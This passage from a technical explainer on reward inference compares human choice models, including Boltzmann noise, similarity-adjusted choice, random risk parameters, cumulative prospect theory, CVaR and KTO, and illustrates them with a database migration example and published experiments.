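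That matters for risky plans, where the designer needs to know how bad an outcome is as well as which plan people prefer. In the database example, 73% choose the fast plan when β is 1 and lost records are worth −20. Suppose the designer has plenty of answers and already knows the values of the other outcomes. If the designer assumes β is 2, the inferred value of lost records is −25. If the assumed β is 0.5, the inferred value is −10, and at one third it is zero. Underestimating β is the dangerous error in this example because it makes losing records seem less bad than it is.

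Fitting β also fails to correct for some biases. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, people who fixed on the most intense moment of an experience, and people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. When learning from demonstrations, a fitted β improved on the default for the first two groups but not for the optimists. The best β for an optimist varied a lot between reward functions, so a value measured in calibration on one did not carry over to others. At some levels of optimism, no reward function combined with Boltzmann noise came close to reproducing the behaviour. Optimism is the only one of the three biases that concerns probabilities, so calibrating β is a poor way to correct for people misjudging risk.

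The evidence from people is thin, since only seven took part. Each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions, through an interface deliberately designed to make demonstrations awkward. Fitting β improved the rewards learned from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the system chose which type of feedback to ask for, because β then affects which questions it asks as well as how it interprets the answers. In simulations, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when people were unreliable, and less informative when they were reliable.

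For the migration plans, a designer could calibrate β on choices between guaranteed outcomes, such as a return of 6 or a return of 7. If the calibration questions included gambles, any dislike of risk would look like noise. But people may be less consistent about gambles than about guaranteed outcomes, and the calibrated β would then be too high for questions about risky plans.

### Giving each comparison its own β

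Horter and colleagues, who lower β for answers that a language model suspects of bias, calculate it from D, the model's estimate of the probability of bias:

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-k(\theta - D))}$$

The threshold θ sets how suspicious an answer must be before its weight is reduced, and k sets how sharply the weight drops. The researchers built a training set from multiple-choice questions about 29 biases, with three biased answers for every correct one. A language model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time before training and 67.6% after training with the variable β. Training with any of the fixed β values they tried resulted in about 1.7% correct answers, as did training with a random β.

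These figures come from simulated labels on questions with a known right answer, and the gains depended on how often the judge recognised each bias. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four on which it was close to guessing.

Because β depends on which answer the person gave, the formula no longer produces two probabilities that sum to 1. If a choice of A gets a β of 0.9 and a choice of B gets 0.1, and A is ahead by 1, the "probabilities" are 71% and 48%. The method can therefore weight answers, but it can't predict how many people will choose each plan. It also requires somebody to decide what counts as a bias. A person who turns down the fast migration might be overreacting to a small probability or might have thought carefully about losing the records.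 Horter and colleagues acknowledge the danger of paternalism, which is greater here than for their test questions because there is no answer key for how much risk a person should accept.

### Near-duplicate options

The Boltzmann model also fails when some options are nearly identical. Suppose there are two equally good routes to a destination, one to the left of an obstacle and one to the right. The model predicts that half of people will go left. Adding two more routes on the right that barely differ from the first lowers the predicted share going left to a quarter, although the real decision hasn't changed.

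In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested this on 77 people recruited online. When the map had one good route on each side, 47.5% of participants chose the left. A separate group of 37 saw the same map with three good routes on the right, and 41% chose the left. Given the first group's preferences, the Boltzmann model predicts 23% for the second group, significantly less than the observed 41%.

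The researchers' alternative, LESS, divides each option's exponential weight by a measure of how many similar options there are:

$$P(c) \propto \frac{\exp(R(c))}{\sum_{c'} s(c, c')}$$

Here R is reward and s measures similarity. Three identical routes each get a third of the weight, so together they count as one. LESS predicted that 47.5% of people would still go left, and the observed 41% did not differ significantly from that. With 37 people, this is weak evidence for LESS but reasonable evidence against the plain Boltzmann model.

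Duplicates can distort the results when people choose from a list of more than two plans, or when they give demonstrations, where the options include a continuum of similar trajectories. They can't distort a comparison between two plans. Suppose an agent offers the slow migration and three versions of the fast one that differ only in the order of the tables. If people ignore the difference, 73% still choose a fast plan, about 24% for each version, while 27% choose the slow plan. A designer who treats the four as separate options will conclude that the fast plan is worth slightly less than the slow one, and that lost records are worth −31 instead of −20.

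LESS requires the designer to decide what makes two options similar, and it didn't always help. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, then repeatedly inferred rewards from the demonstrations, using different random samples of alternative trajectories. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent results than the Boltzmann model from a single demonstration and small samples. When the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. They didn't know the true rewards, so they couldn't tell which model was more accurate.

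### Forced answers between incomparable plans

A comparison normally requires people to pick one option. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that forcing a choice can make a rational person look unreliable. For example, someone may care about both speed and privacy without having a fixed rate of exchange between them. If one plan is faster and the other more private, neither is better for her overall. When she has to choose, she settles on a weighting for that occasion, and she may use a different one next time.

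Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the amounts by which plan x beats plan y on the two scales. If the weight on the first scale varies around an average of t, with standard deviation τ, then

$$P(x \succ y) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{t\,\Delta_1 + (1-t)\,\Delta_2}{\tau\,|\Delta_1 - \Delta_2|}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The top of the fraction is the average advantage of x, and the bottom is the apparent noise, which grows with the conflict between the two scales.

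When t = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, the person chooses a plan that is better by 3 on speed and worse by 2 on privacy 84% of the time. The plan's average advantage is 0.5. A plan that is better by 0.5 on both scales has the same average advantage, but she always chooses it, so no single β fits both choice rates.

If the outcomes become more severe and both differences grow tenfold, the noise grows in proportion to the advantage, so the formula still gives a share of 84%. Under the Boltzmann model, people choose more consistently as the stakes rise, so someone fitting that model would wrongly infer from the unchanged 84% that the stakes had not risen.

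Near-ties also produce inconsistent answers, but Benavoli and colleagues distinguish them from choices between incomparable plans. If two plans are nearly equal on a single scale, a small improvement to one should lead most people to choose it, whereas the same improvement usually has little effect if the plans are incomparable. They propose letting people answer that they can't choose, and learning several utility functions instead of one. They demonstrate this with simulated choices, which don't show how often real evaluators face incomparable plans or whether they would use the extra answer to avoid hard questions.

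The mistake also affects how an agent treats its overseers. In the model that Benavoli and colleagues analyse, deferring to a person is never the best option for an assistant that is certain what she wants and regards her choices as noisy. Forced comparisons can make her choices look noisy when the only cause is a conflict of values.

### Differences that people fail to notice

People may also split evenly because they missed something. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close from comparisons that are hard because the difference is hidden. One migration plan might include a tested backup, described on page 12, and most evaluators won't read that far. Xing writes the log-odds of choosing an option in comparison z as

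$$\ell_z = \eta_z + \beta_z \Delta_z$$

where Δ is the difference in value that careful thought would reveal, β is the attention that this comparison gets, and η is a default tendency, such as favouring the shorter or more confident plan. The form comes from the theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of information against the effort of getting it. A costly detail has a low β.

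Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most people choose correctly in every pair. Suppose plan A is the best of three and C the worst, but A's advantages are hard to see. A beats B and C 55% of the time each, while B beats C 75% of the time. When every pair is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their total wins. In a round that compares each pair once, B averages 1.20 wins and A averages 1.10, so the model ranks B first.

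We can't tell from choices alone what went wrong, because choices depend on the product of attention and value, and on a default that could be almost anything. We also need more answers as attention falls. Xing proves that the number needed to tell which of two options is better grows in proportion to 1/(β²Δ²), where β is attention and Δ is the difference in value between the options, so halving people's attention quadruples that number.

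If a single Bradley-Terry reward function describes everyone's choices, the log-odds around a loop of comparisons (A against B, B against C, C against A) must sum to zero. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from language models, Xing found sums too far from zero to be sampling error. This is good evidence against a single Bradley-Terry reward for all voters. It is weaker evidence for limited attention, because differences in taste or incomparable options could produce the same pattern. In a separate experiment on visual comparisons, people's response times contained information about the size of the difference that was missing from their answers.

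A designer who sees a 50–50 split between two plans should find out why before treating them as equally good. Pointing out the relevant details or giving people more time should shift the split if they had missed a real difference, but have little effect if the plans are close in value.

### When more risk aversion predicts more risk-taking

Risky plans bring a further problem, which arises even if people notice everything and can compare any two options. Suppose a designer uses expected utility as the valuation rule, adds logit noise, and wants to infer how risk-averse people are. A common choice of utility function for an amount x is

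$$u(x) = \frac{x^{1-r}}{1-r}$$

with u(x) = ln x when r = 1. The parameter r measures risk aversion: zero means indifference to risk, and a higher r means a stronger dislike of it. The question is whether people prefer 50 for certain or an even chance of 120 or 10.

A person with r = 0.5 is almost indifferent between the gamble and a certain 50. For her, the gamble is as good as a certain 49.8, which economists call its certainty equivalent. The certainty equivalent drops to 40.4 at r = 0.8, 34.6 at r = 1 and 18.5 at r = 2. A more risk-averse person values the gamble less relative to a certain 50, so she should choose it less often. At β = 1, however, the logit model predicts that she chooses it 49%, 39%, 41% and 49% of the time for these four values of r.

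This happens because raising r also shrinks the utility scale. The amounts 10 and 120 are 15.6 units of utility apart at r = 0.5, but only 0.09 apart at r = 2. The noise stays the same size, so at r = 2 it outweighs the utility difference between even these very different amounts, and the model treats an extremely cautious person as nearly indifferent between them.

If 45% of people choose the gamble, the model fits equally well with r at about 0.55 or about 1.30. An agent with the lower value would turn down a certain 40 to take the gamble, while an agent with the higher one would accept any certain amount above 28. A second question offering 35 for certain instead of 50 can distinguish the two values, because the model predicts that 85% choose the gamble at the lower value and 48% at the higher one. Adjusting r within the risk-averse range can't bring the predicted share below about 39%,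 so if only 20% of people take the gamble, β has to be higher.

Apesteguia and Ballester (2018), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, showed that this problem can arise with either of the utility curves that economists use most. When a model adds independent noise to expected utility, the predicted chance of taking the riskier option can start rising again once risk aversion passes a certain level. With the curve above, the predictions also depend on the unit of money. Counting the same amounts in hundreds, and keeping β at 1, changes the four predictions to 50%, 45%, 41% and 3%. The reversal disappears from these four values only because the change of unit alters the effect of β differently at each level of r.

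### Putting the noise somewhere else

Apesteguia and Ballester solve this problem by making risk aversion itself random. In their random-parameter model, a person draws a value of r each time she chooses and then follows it without error. She takes the gamble whenever her r is below the point of indifference, which is about 0.49 here. Raising her average r therefore always lowers the predicted chance that she takes the gamble, as it should.

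Wilcox (2011), in *Stochastically More Risk Averse*, keeps the noise on expected utility but rescales it. His contextual utility model divides the difference in expected utility by the distance between the best and worst outcomes in the comparison:

$$P(\text{risky}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\left(-\lambda\,\dfrac{EU(\text{risky}) - EU(\text{safe})}{u(x_{\max}) - u(x_{\min})}\right)}$$

The parameter λ plays the role of β. Dividing by the range cancels the shrinking of the utility scale. A simpler option is to apply logit noise to certainty equivalents, which are in units of money for any value of r.

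The table gives each model's prediction for the same question. The random-parameter column uses a logistic distribution of r with a scale of 0.5, the contextual-utility column uses λ = 5, and the certainty-equivalent column uses β = 0.1. These noise settings are arbitrary, so only the direction within each column is meaningful.

| Risk aversion (r) | Logit on expected utility | Random r | Contextual utility | Logit on certainty equivalents |
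|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 39% | 35% | 39% | 28% |
| 1 | 41% | 27% | 32% | 18% |
| 2 | 49% | 5% | 13% | 4% |

All three remedies work for this question, but a rare disaster can bring the problem back for two of them. Suppose both options carry the same one-in-ten chance of leaving the person with only 1. As r rises from 1 to 2, the predicted share choosing the riskier option rises from 41% to 46% in the contextual model and from 28% to 46% in the certainty-equivalent model. The random-parameter model's predictions don't change, because the shared risk cancels out when the options' expected utilities are compared.

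The random-parameter model is not obviously right here. An extremely risk-averse person cares mostly about the worst outcome, so she may well be nearly indifferent between the two plans if they share the same one. Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, argue that critics have required choice probabilities to fall in some comparisons where it is unclear that they should. They propose a weaker requirement and show that some existing models meet it, including one that adds noise to certainty equivalents and uses an exponential utility curve.

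Contextual utility has a further weakness when disasters are extreme. Suppose two plans are worth 7 and 6, and both have a one-in-a-million chance of ending at −1,000. For someone who values plans by expected return, the range from worst to best outcome is 1,007, and at λ = 5 the model predicts an almost exact 50–50 split. People would probably ignore this remote shared risk and choose the better plan.

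The random-parameter model errs in the opposite direction. People with any value of r prefer more money to less, so under this model nobody ever picks a plan that is worse in every possible outcome. A single such answer makes the probability of the whole dataset zero under the model. The designer can fix this by adding a small constant chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues did.

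With that addition, the random-parameter model is the best starting point for estimating how much risk people will accept, if the values of the outcomes are already known. If the designer prefers logit noise on expected utility for its simplicity, it is worth plotting the predicted share against r for every question before asking anyone. Where the curve turns back up, the designer cannot use the answers to that question to tell a cautious person from a nearly indifferent one.

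## Modelling how people value a risky plan

If β is 1 and only 30% of people choose the fast migration, the Boltzmann model implies that people value it at about 5.15, which is 0.85 less than the slow plan. The fast migration's expected return is 7, which is 1.85 more than people value it, and each valuation rule explains this gap differently.

### Expected return and concave utility

If the valuation rule is expected return, the only unknown is x, the value of lost records. The designer solves 0.9 × 10 + 0.1x = 5.15 and gets x = −38.5 instead of −20.

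Expected utility leads to the same number. If the designer sets u(10) = 10 and u(6) = 6, which fixes the zero point and unit, the 30% share implies that u(−20) = −38.5. The curve through these three points is concave. The two rules are equivalent for choices among these outcomes, and differ only in whether −38.5 represents the reward itself or a reward of −20 combined with a dislike of risk.

A concave utility curve usually adds one parameter. It can represent people who become more cautious as the stakes rise, but it has trouble fitting choices over both small and large stakes. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) cites the economist Matthew Rabin's theorem that very little risk aversion over moderate stakes implies unrealistically strong risk aversion over large ones. For example, under the exponential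 curve u(x) = −exp(−ax), someone who is indifferent between accepting and refusing an even chance of losing 100 or winning 110 has an a of about 0.0009. She would then refuse an even chance of losing 800 however large the prize was. A designer who fits such a curve to people's answers about minor bugs and extends it to disasters will probably overestimate their caution.

Expected utility also requires a given change in probability to matter equally anywhere between 0 and 1. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, tested a version of this requirement on 156 money managers. In the first problem, the managers chose between $25,000 for certain and a bet on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. The bet paid $25,000 if the index fell or rose by less than 30 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $75,000 if it rose by more than 35. In the second problem, both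 options paid nothing if the index fell or rose by less than 30 points, and the other payoffs stayed the same. Under expected utility, a payoff that both options share should not affect the choice, but 68% took the certain $25,000 in the first problem and 77% took the bet on $75,000 in the second. No utility curve can reproduce the choices of the 53% who did both.

### Cumulative prospect theory

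Tversky and Kahneman's alternative, cumulative prospect theory, changes both the outcomes and the probabilities. It measures each outcome x as a gain or loss from a reference point, such as what the person has now or expected to get, and values it as

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{a} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-x)^{b} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

Exponents below 1 make each further unit of gain or loss matter less than the one before. A λ above 1 represents loss aversion, the tendency to react more strongly to losses than to equal gains. The median estimates in 1992 were 0.88 for both exponents and 2.25 for λ.

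Probability weighting uses one function for gains and another for losses:

$$w^{+}(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}, \qquad w^{-}(p) = \frac{p^{\delta}}{\left(p^{\delta} + (1-p)^{\delta}\right)^{1/\delta}}$$

With the 1992 values of γ = 0.61 and δ = 0.69, these functions inflate small probabilities and shrink large ones. A 10% chance of a loss gets a weight of 17%, and a 50% chance gets 45%.

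The theory is called "cumulative" because it applies the weighting functions to cumulative probabilities. The weight on a loss is w⁻ of the chance of doing at least that badly, minus w⁻ of the chance of doing strictly worse. Gains are weighted the same way, using the chances of doing at least that well and strictly better. The original 1979 theory transformed each probability separately, which causes problems for plans with many outcomes. Suppose the one-in-ten chance of losing the records consists of ten slightly different failures, each with a 1% chance. Transformed separately, each failure gets a weight of about 4%, for a total of about 40%. Under the cumulative rule, their weights still add up to 17%.

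Together, the two transformations produce what Tversky and Kahneman call a fourfold pattern. With the 1992 values, a 5% chance of winning 100 is worth about as much as a certain 10, twice its expected return, so people buy lottery tickets. A 95% chance of winning 100 is worth only 77. People would pay about 8 to escape a 5% chance of losing 100, but no more than 83 to escape a 95% chance of the same loss. They are cautious about unlikely losses and willing to gamble when a loss is likely. This is hard to explain with a utility curve over total wealth, because the same person is risk-averse and risk-seeking over the same amounts.

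Cumulative prospect theory adds five parameters and a reference point to expected return. In the database example, a reference point of 0 makes success worth 7.6 and lost records worth −31.4. Their weights are 0.71 and 0.17, so the fast plan is worth about 0.05, compared with 4.8 for the slow plan. With β at 1 on this new scale, only about 1% of people would choose the fast plan. If people had been counting on a fast and flawless migration, the reference point would be 10, the slow plan would count as a loss, and people would split almost evenly between the same two plans. The designer can't observe the reference point directly, and Tversky and Kahneman say there is no formal theory of framing to predict it.

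The weights for very rare outcomes are also unreliable. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. Formulas that overweight them can also differ widely. Tung and colleagues use one by Drazen Prelec, w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ). With γ set to 0.69, it agrees with the 1992 loss function at one in ten, where both give about 17%. At one in a thousand, the 1992 function gives 0.8% and Prelec's gives 2.3%. At one in a million, the 1992 function gives about 70 in a million and Prelec's about 2,200. If a designer fits either formula to one-in-ten risks and applies it to one-in-a-million disasters, the answer depends mostly on the choice of formula.

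### Coherent risk measures

Singh and colleagues, extending earlier work led by Anirudha Majumdar, use a different family of rules, called coherent risk measures. A risk measure turns an uncertain cost into a single number, and it is coherent if it satisfies four axioms. Stated for returns rather than costs, the first is that a plan that never does worse than another cannot have a lower value. The second is that adding a fixed amount to every outcome adds that amount to the value, and the third is that doubling every outcome doubles the value. The fourth is that the value of two plans combined is at least the sum of their separate values, so diversifying never lowers the value.

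The best-known example is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst share α of cases. In the database example, the fast plan is worth 7 when α is 1, because the average then covers every case. It is worth 4 at α = 0.5 and −20 at α = 0.1, where the average covers only the cases in which records are lost. Lowering α, the single extra parameter, therefore moves CVaR from the plain average to the worst case.

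Any coherent risk measure also has a second description. The person has a set 𝒫 of probability distributions in mind and values a plan by the least favourable one:

$$V(L) = \min_{q \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_i q_i x_i$$

This is the expected return if 𝒫 contains only the true distribution, and the worst outcome if 𝒫 contains every distribution. The description also covers people who don't trust the odds. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People prefer to draw from the first urn whether red or black wins $10. Someone who thinks red could make up anything from 40% to 60% of the second urn values a bet on either colour at $4 there, compared with $5 for the first urn. In the database example, an evaluator might accept 10% as the best estimate but plan for 16%.

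To infer the set 𝒫 when the costs are known, Singh and colleagues start with every possible distribution and use each observed choice to rule some out. If the person follows the model without error, the remaining set always contains the true 𝒫, so with little data the method overestimates their caution. In a simulated system with three possible disturbances, about 20 choices were enough to approximate 𝒫 closely.

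They also tested the approach on ten people in a driving simulator, who had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. With about a minute of data from each person, the model could reproduce driving styles from nearly risk-neutral to highly cautious. It predicted their driving better than a model based on expected cost, especially when a collision was possible. These results are encouraging for modelling how people respond to possible severe outcomes, although the sample was small and nobody faced a real crash.

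The table compares the rules. For general coherent measures, the number of parameters depends on how the designer describes the set 𝒫.

| Valuation rule | Parameters beyond expected return | Patterns it can represent | Patterns it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | None | Indifference to risk | Any other attitude to risk |
| Expected utility with a concave curve | Usually one | Caution that depends on the stakes | The money managers' choices |
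| Cumulative prospect theory | Five, plus a reference point | Loss aversion and the fourfold pattern | Effects of the rival option on a plan's value |
| CVaR | One | Extra weight on the worst cases | A taste for lottery tickets |
| General coherent risk measures | Depends on 𝒫 | Distrust of the stated odds | Caution that rises when every stake doubles |

### How a good fit can reverse a decision

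Several of these rules fit the 30% share equally well. If the lost records stay at −20, the values of outcomes are untransformed, the loss has weight w and success has weight 1 − w, then the fast plan is worth 10 − 30w. This equals 5.15 when w is 16%, which is close to the 17% from the 1992 loss function. CVaR with α = 0.62 also fits, because the loss then makes up 16% of the cases in the average.

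Now suppose a different database has a 50% chance of losing its records, and the only alternative to the fast migration is to abandon the project at a sure loss of 8.

| Explanation of the 30% | Fast plan, 10% risk | Fast plan, 50% risk | Certain loss of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return, with the loss at −38.5 | 5.15 | −14.2 | −38.5 |
| Probability weighting, with the loss at −20 | 5.15 | −3.6 | −20 |
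| CVaR at α = 0.62, with the loss at −20 | 5.15 | −14.2 | −20 |

An agent that uses the first explanation accepts the certain loss of 8, while an agent that uses the second takes the fast plan. The second agent would still take the fast plan if it used the loss of 20 with the true probabilities, because the plan's expected loss is then 5. The disagreement therefore doesn't depend on whether an agent should copy people's weighting.

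The first and third explanations are harder to tell apart. For any chance of loss p up to 62%, both give the fast plan a value of 10 − 48.5p, so no question about the fast plan in this range can distinguish them, however many people answer it. Their predictions differ on how much return people would give up to prevent an otherwise certain loss of the records.

### Drivers and tower builders

In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) tested whether robots predict people better with cumulative prospect theory than with Boltzmann choice on expected reward. Their first study asked 30 people recruited online to imagine returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. Running a red light meant a $500 ticket, while stopping meant a fine for returning the car late. They varied the chance that the light would turn red (5% or 95%), the time allowed, and what they told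 people about the odds. Each person answered some questions without knowing the odds, some after reading the probability, and some after reading what had happened to earlier drivers, for example that 19 of the last 380 cars to accelerate had met a red light.

Most people stopped in every condition, even though accelerating had the higher expected reward when the risk was 5%. They chose the better option in 93% of trials where the expected rewards were far apart, so carelessness alone does not explain their choices. The two models fitted equally well at a risk of 95%, but only the prospect theory model reproduced the majority for stopping at 5%. It did so by inflating both the chance of a red light and the loss from running it.

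In the second study, people built a tower of cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 but fell about 80% of the time, so its expected reward was 21. According to a summary from the Stanford AI Lab, people preferred the stable tower 84% of the time in preliminary studies. Ten people then built towers in the laboratory, after ten practice rounds each, and chose the stable one in 75% of trials. When the robot used the prospect theory model, it reached for the right cup more often, the team finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance. People also rated the teamwork as more efficient, but their preference for working with that robot fell just short of statistical significance.

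These results are good evidence that people often reject the option with the slightly higher expected reward, but weaker evidence for prospect theory in particular. Kwon and colleagues measured accuracy on the same answers they used to fit the models, which favours the model with more parameters, and they acknowledge that this model could overfit. The Boltzmann model could not have succeeded, because with known rewards and any positive β it always predicts that people will choose the option with the higher expected reward more often.

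The 1992 parameter values would have failed as well. They make the unstable tower worth the same as a certain 23 points or so, because they raise its 20% chance of success to 26%. With these values and β = 1 on the transformed scale, the model predicts that 85% of people would choose the unstable tower, but only 25% did. One possible reason is that people learned the odds from practice, and people tend to underweight rare events they learn about from experience. They may also have disliked watching a tower fall, regardless of the points. Either way, a designer should fit the parameters to the kind of question people are answering, rather than copy them from studies of choices about money.

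In both studies the researchers knew the rewards, so they could see the expected-reward model fail. In reward inference the rewards are unknown, and a wrong estimate of them can hide the model's error. A designer who didn't know the value of the unstable tower could explain the 75% at β = 1 by estimating that value at 94.5 points instead of 105. The model would then fit that answer perfectly, so the designer couldn't detect the mistake from it.

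### A robot learning from simulated users

Tung and colleagues tested this kind of error in 2026 with a simulated robot moving among pedestrians. Their synthetic users judged its actions by five features: clearance from pedestrians, how far pedestrians had to deviate, progress to the goal, smoothness and collisions. Some users followed expected utility, while others followed cumulative prospect theory with either the 1992 parameter values or stronger ones. The researchers trained two learners on the users' comparisons, one that assumed expected utility and one that estimated the prospect theory parameters along with the reward.

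Each learner did better when its assumption matched the users. With prospect theory users, the prospect theory learner improved steadily as it received more comparisons, while the expected-utility learner's regret stayed higher. With expected-utility users, the simpler expected-utility learner did better. The researchers attribute this to prospect theory's extra parameters, which add flexibility that isn't needed to fit the data and can make learning less efficient.

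The results are averages over five random seeds, and the researchers leave tests with people to future work. The score also measures how good the learner's chosen action was by the user's standards, including the user's attitude to risk. A low score shows that the learner can choose on the user's behalf, but doesn't directly show that the learner has separated the reward from the risk attitude. This matters because, as the table above shows, two explanations can predict all the same actions in one setting but different actions in the next.

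### Predicting choices across thousands of gambles

Large collections of choices make it easier to judge how often real people follow prospect theory. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, 2019) introduced one with over 240,000 judgements on more than 13,000 problems. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) analysed choices on 9,831 problems, each a pair of gambles. The largest earlier collection, from *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019), had fewer than 300 problems.

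Peterson and colleagues let neural networks learn the best curves for each theory instead of choosing a formula in advance. They then checked how often each theory predicted the option most people chose on problems left out of the fitting.

| Theory | Majority choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, with a learned utility curve | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory, with learned curves for value and probability | 82.3% |
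| A mixture of theories | 84.2% |
| An unconstrained network that sees both gambles | 84.8% |

Prospect theory beats expected utility by less than one percentage point. None of 21 other well-known theories did better than prospect theory, so it is a sensible benchmark, but expected utility with a good utility curve can also predict most of what it gets right. The learned weighting function inflated low and medium probabilities, though much less than classic studies suggest. Peterson and colleagues think this is partly because classic studies used a narrower range of problems.

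The improvement from 82.3% to 84.8% came largely from dropping the assumption that each gamble has a fixed value regardless of the alternative. How people valued one gamble depended on the other, especially on the other's outcomes. This affects reward inference because the Boltzmann formula gives each plan a single value V(c), whatever it is compared with. If people also judge AI plans by contrast, the value inferred from comparing the fast migration with the slow one may not apply when the alternative is to abandon the project.

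The mixture of theories represents this dependence in a form that people can interpret. It has two utility curves, one of them loss-averse, and two probability weighting functions, one linear and one that inflates small probabilities. A network sets the blend for each problem, mainly based on the possible outcomes. The worst outcome and the number of losses best predicted which weighting function was used. This suggests that people comparing risky plans may weight probabilities differently when a severe loss is possible than when all the outcomes are good.

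The amount of data should determine how complicated a rule the designer uses. With as few problems as earlier studies had, the established formulas outperformed the neural networks, and the cumulative version of prospect theory outperformed the original. With thousands of problems, the neural networks outperformed the formulas, and the original version of prospect theory slightly outperformed the cumulative one. The review *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) similarly concludes, for robotics, that machine learning can predict decisions better given enough data but probably still benefits from psychological theory.

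Designers who can ask only a few hundred questions should therefore begin with expected return or a one-parameter utility curve, and add a one-parameter weighting function. They should add loss aversion and a reference point if the answers include clear gains and losses and the simpler model predicts new answers badly. The large data sets cannot establish how people weigh disasters, because participants in the 2021 study were paid according to one of their gambles, and no experiment of that kind can put a severe loss at stake. TU Darmstadt's *Dataset bias in machine learned theories of economic decisions* describes a later study of whether machine-learned theories inherit biases from their data, and notes that many kinds of decision remain hard to predict.

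### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Language model developers already use part of prospect theory, but without asking anyone about risk. In Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), introduced by Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), raters only have to label an answer as desirable or undesirable. KTO uses the shape of prospect theory's value function to set how strongly each label changes the model.

The quantity that plays the part of money is the log-ratio

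$$r(x, y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref is the probability under the original model. A positive r means that training has made the answer more likely. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the answers that the model itself would produce. Ethayarajh and colleagues replace the 1992 value function, which is numerically unstable in training, with the logistic function σ:

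$$v(x, y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma(\kappa\,(r - z_0)) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma(\kappa\,(z_0 - r)) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

Training increases the average of v. The constant κ, which the original paper calls β, sets how quickly the value levels off. At κ = 0.1 and λ_D = 1, raising r from z₀ to z₀ + 10 increases the value of a desirable answer by 0.23, while raising it from z₀ + 40 to z₀ + 50 adds only 0.01. The model therefore learns little from desirable answers it already strongly favours, or from labels that strongly contradict it. This limits the harm from mislabelled examples, but it also means the model learns less from difficult examples that are labelled correctly.

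In one comparison, KTO raised a model's score on a set of school mathematics problems to 53.5%, compared with 40.0% for direct preference optimization, a common method that learns from pairs of answers. Removing the reference point reduced KTO's score to 49.5%, and replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line reduced it to 42.0%. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, using the straight line reduced the score from 52.6% to 6.1%. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on KTO to make reasoning models more factual.

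These scores show that the curve is useful for training, but not that people value answers this way, because Ethayarajh and colleagues chose its settings by benchmark performance. Their advice on loss aversion is even the opposite of the 1992 estimates. They generally recommend giving good examples between 1 and 1.5 times as much weight as bad ones, after adjusting for the number of each, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's median participant weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest favouring the bad examples.

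KTO also leaves out probability weighting, on the grounds that people don't see the full range of answers a model could give. *Humanline* (2025) restores it by selecting or clipping training examples to match how likely people would perceive each answer to be. But the probabilities in that method are a language model's chances of producing particular answers, so they don't show how people weigh a one-in-ten chance of losing their records. A designer still has to learn that by asking people about plans with uncertain outcomes.

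## Modelling plans with many steps

Each database plan so far has involved one choice followed by an outcome. Most work that people demonstrate involves many choices, with chance events between them. An engineer who migrates a database by hand copies a table, checks the result, and decides whether to carry on or go back. To infer a reward function from records of such work, a designer needs a choice model for whole sequences. Researchers extend the maximum-entropy assumption to sequences in two ways, which agree when the result of every action is certain but can differ greatly when results depend on chance.

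### Probabilities for whole trajectories

The simpler extension treats a whole trajectory as a single option. Write R(τ) for the return of trajectory τ and set β to 1. If every action has only one possible result, the single-choice formula carries over directly:

$$P(\tau) = \frac{\exp(R(\tau))}{Z}$$

Here Z is the sum of exp(R) over every trajectory the person could have produced. This model suits problems like the taxi routes that Ziebart and colleagues studied, because a left turn reliably leads to the next street.

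For a random environment, designers often multiply by the transition probabilities. Write T(s′ | s, a) for the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The trajectory version of the model is then

$$P(\tau) \propto \left[\prod_t T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\right] \exp(R(\tau))$$

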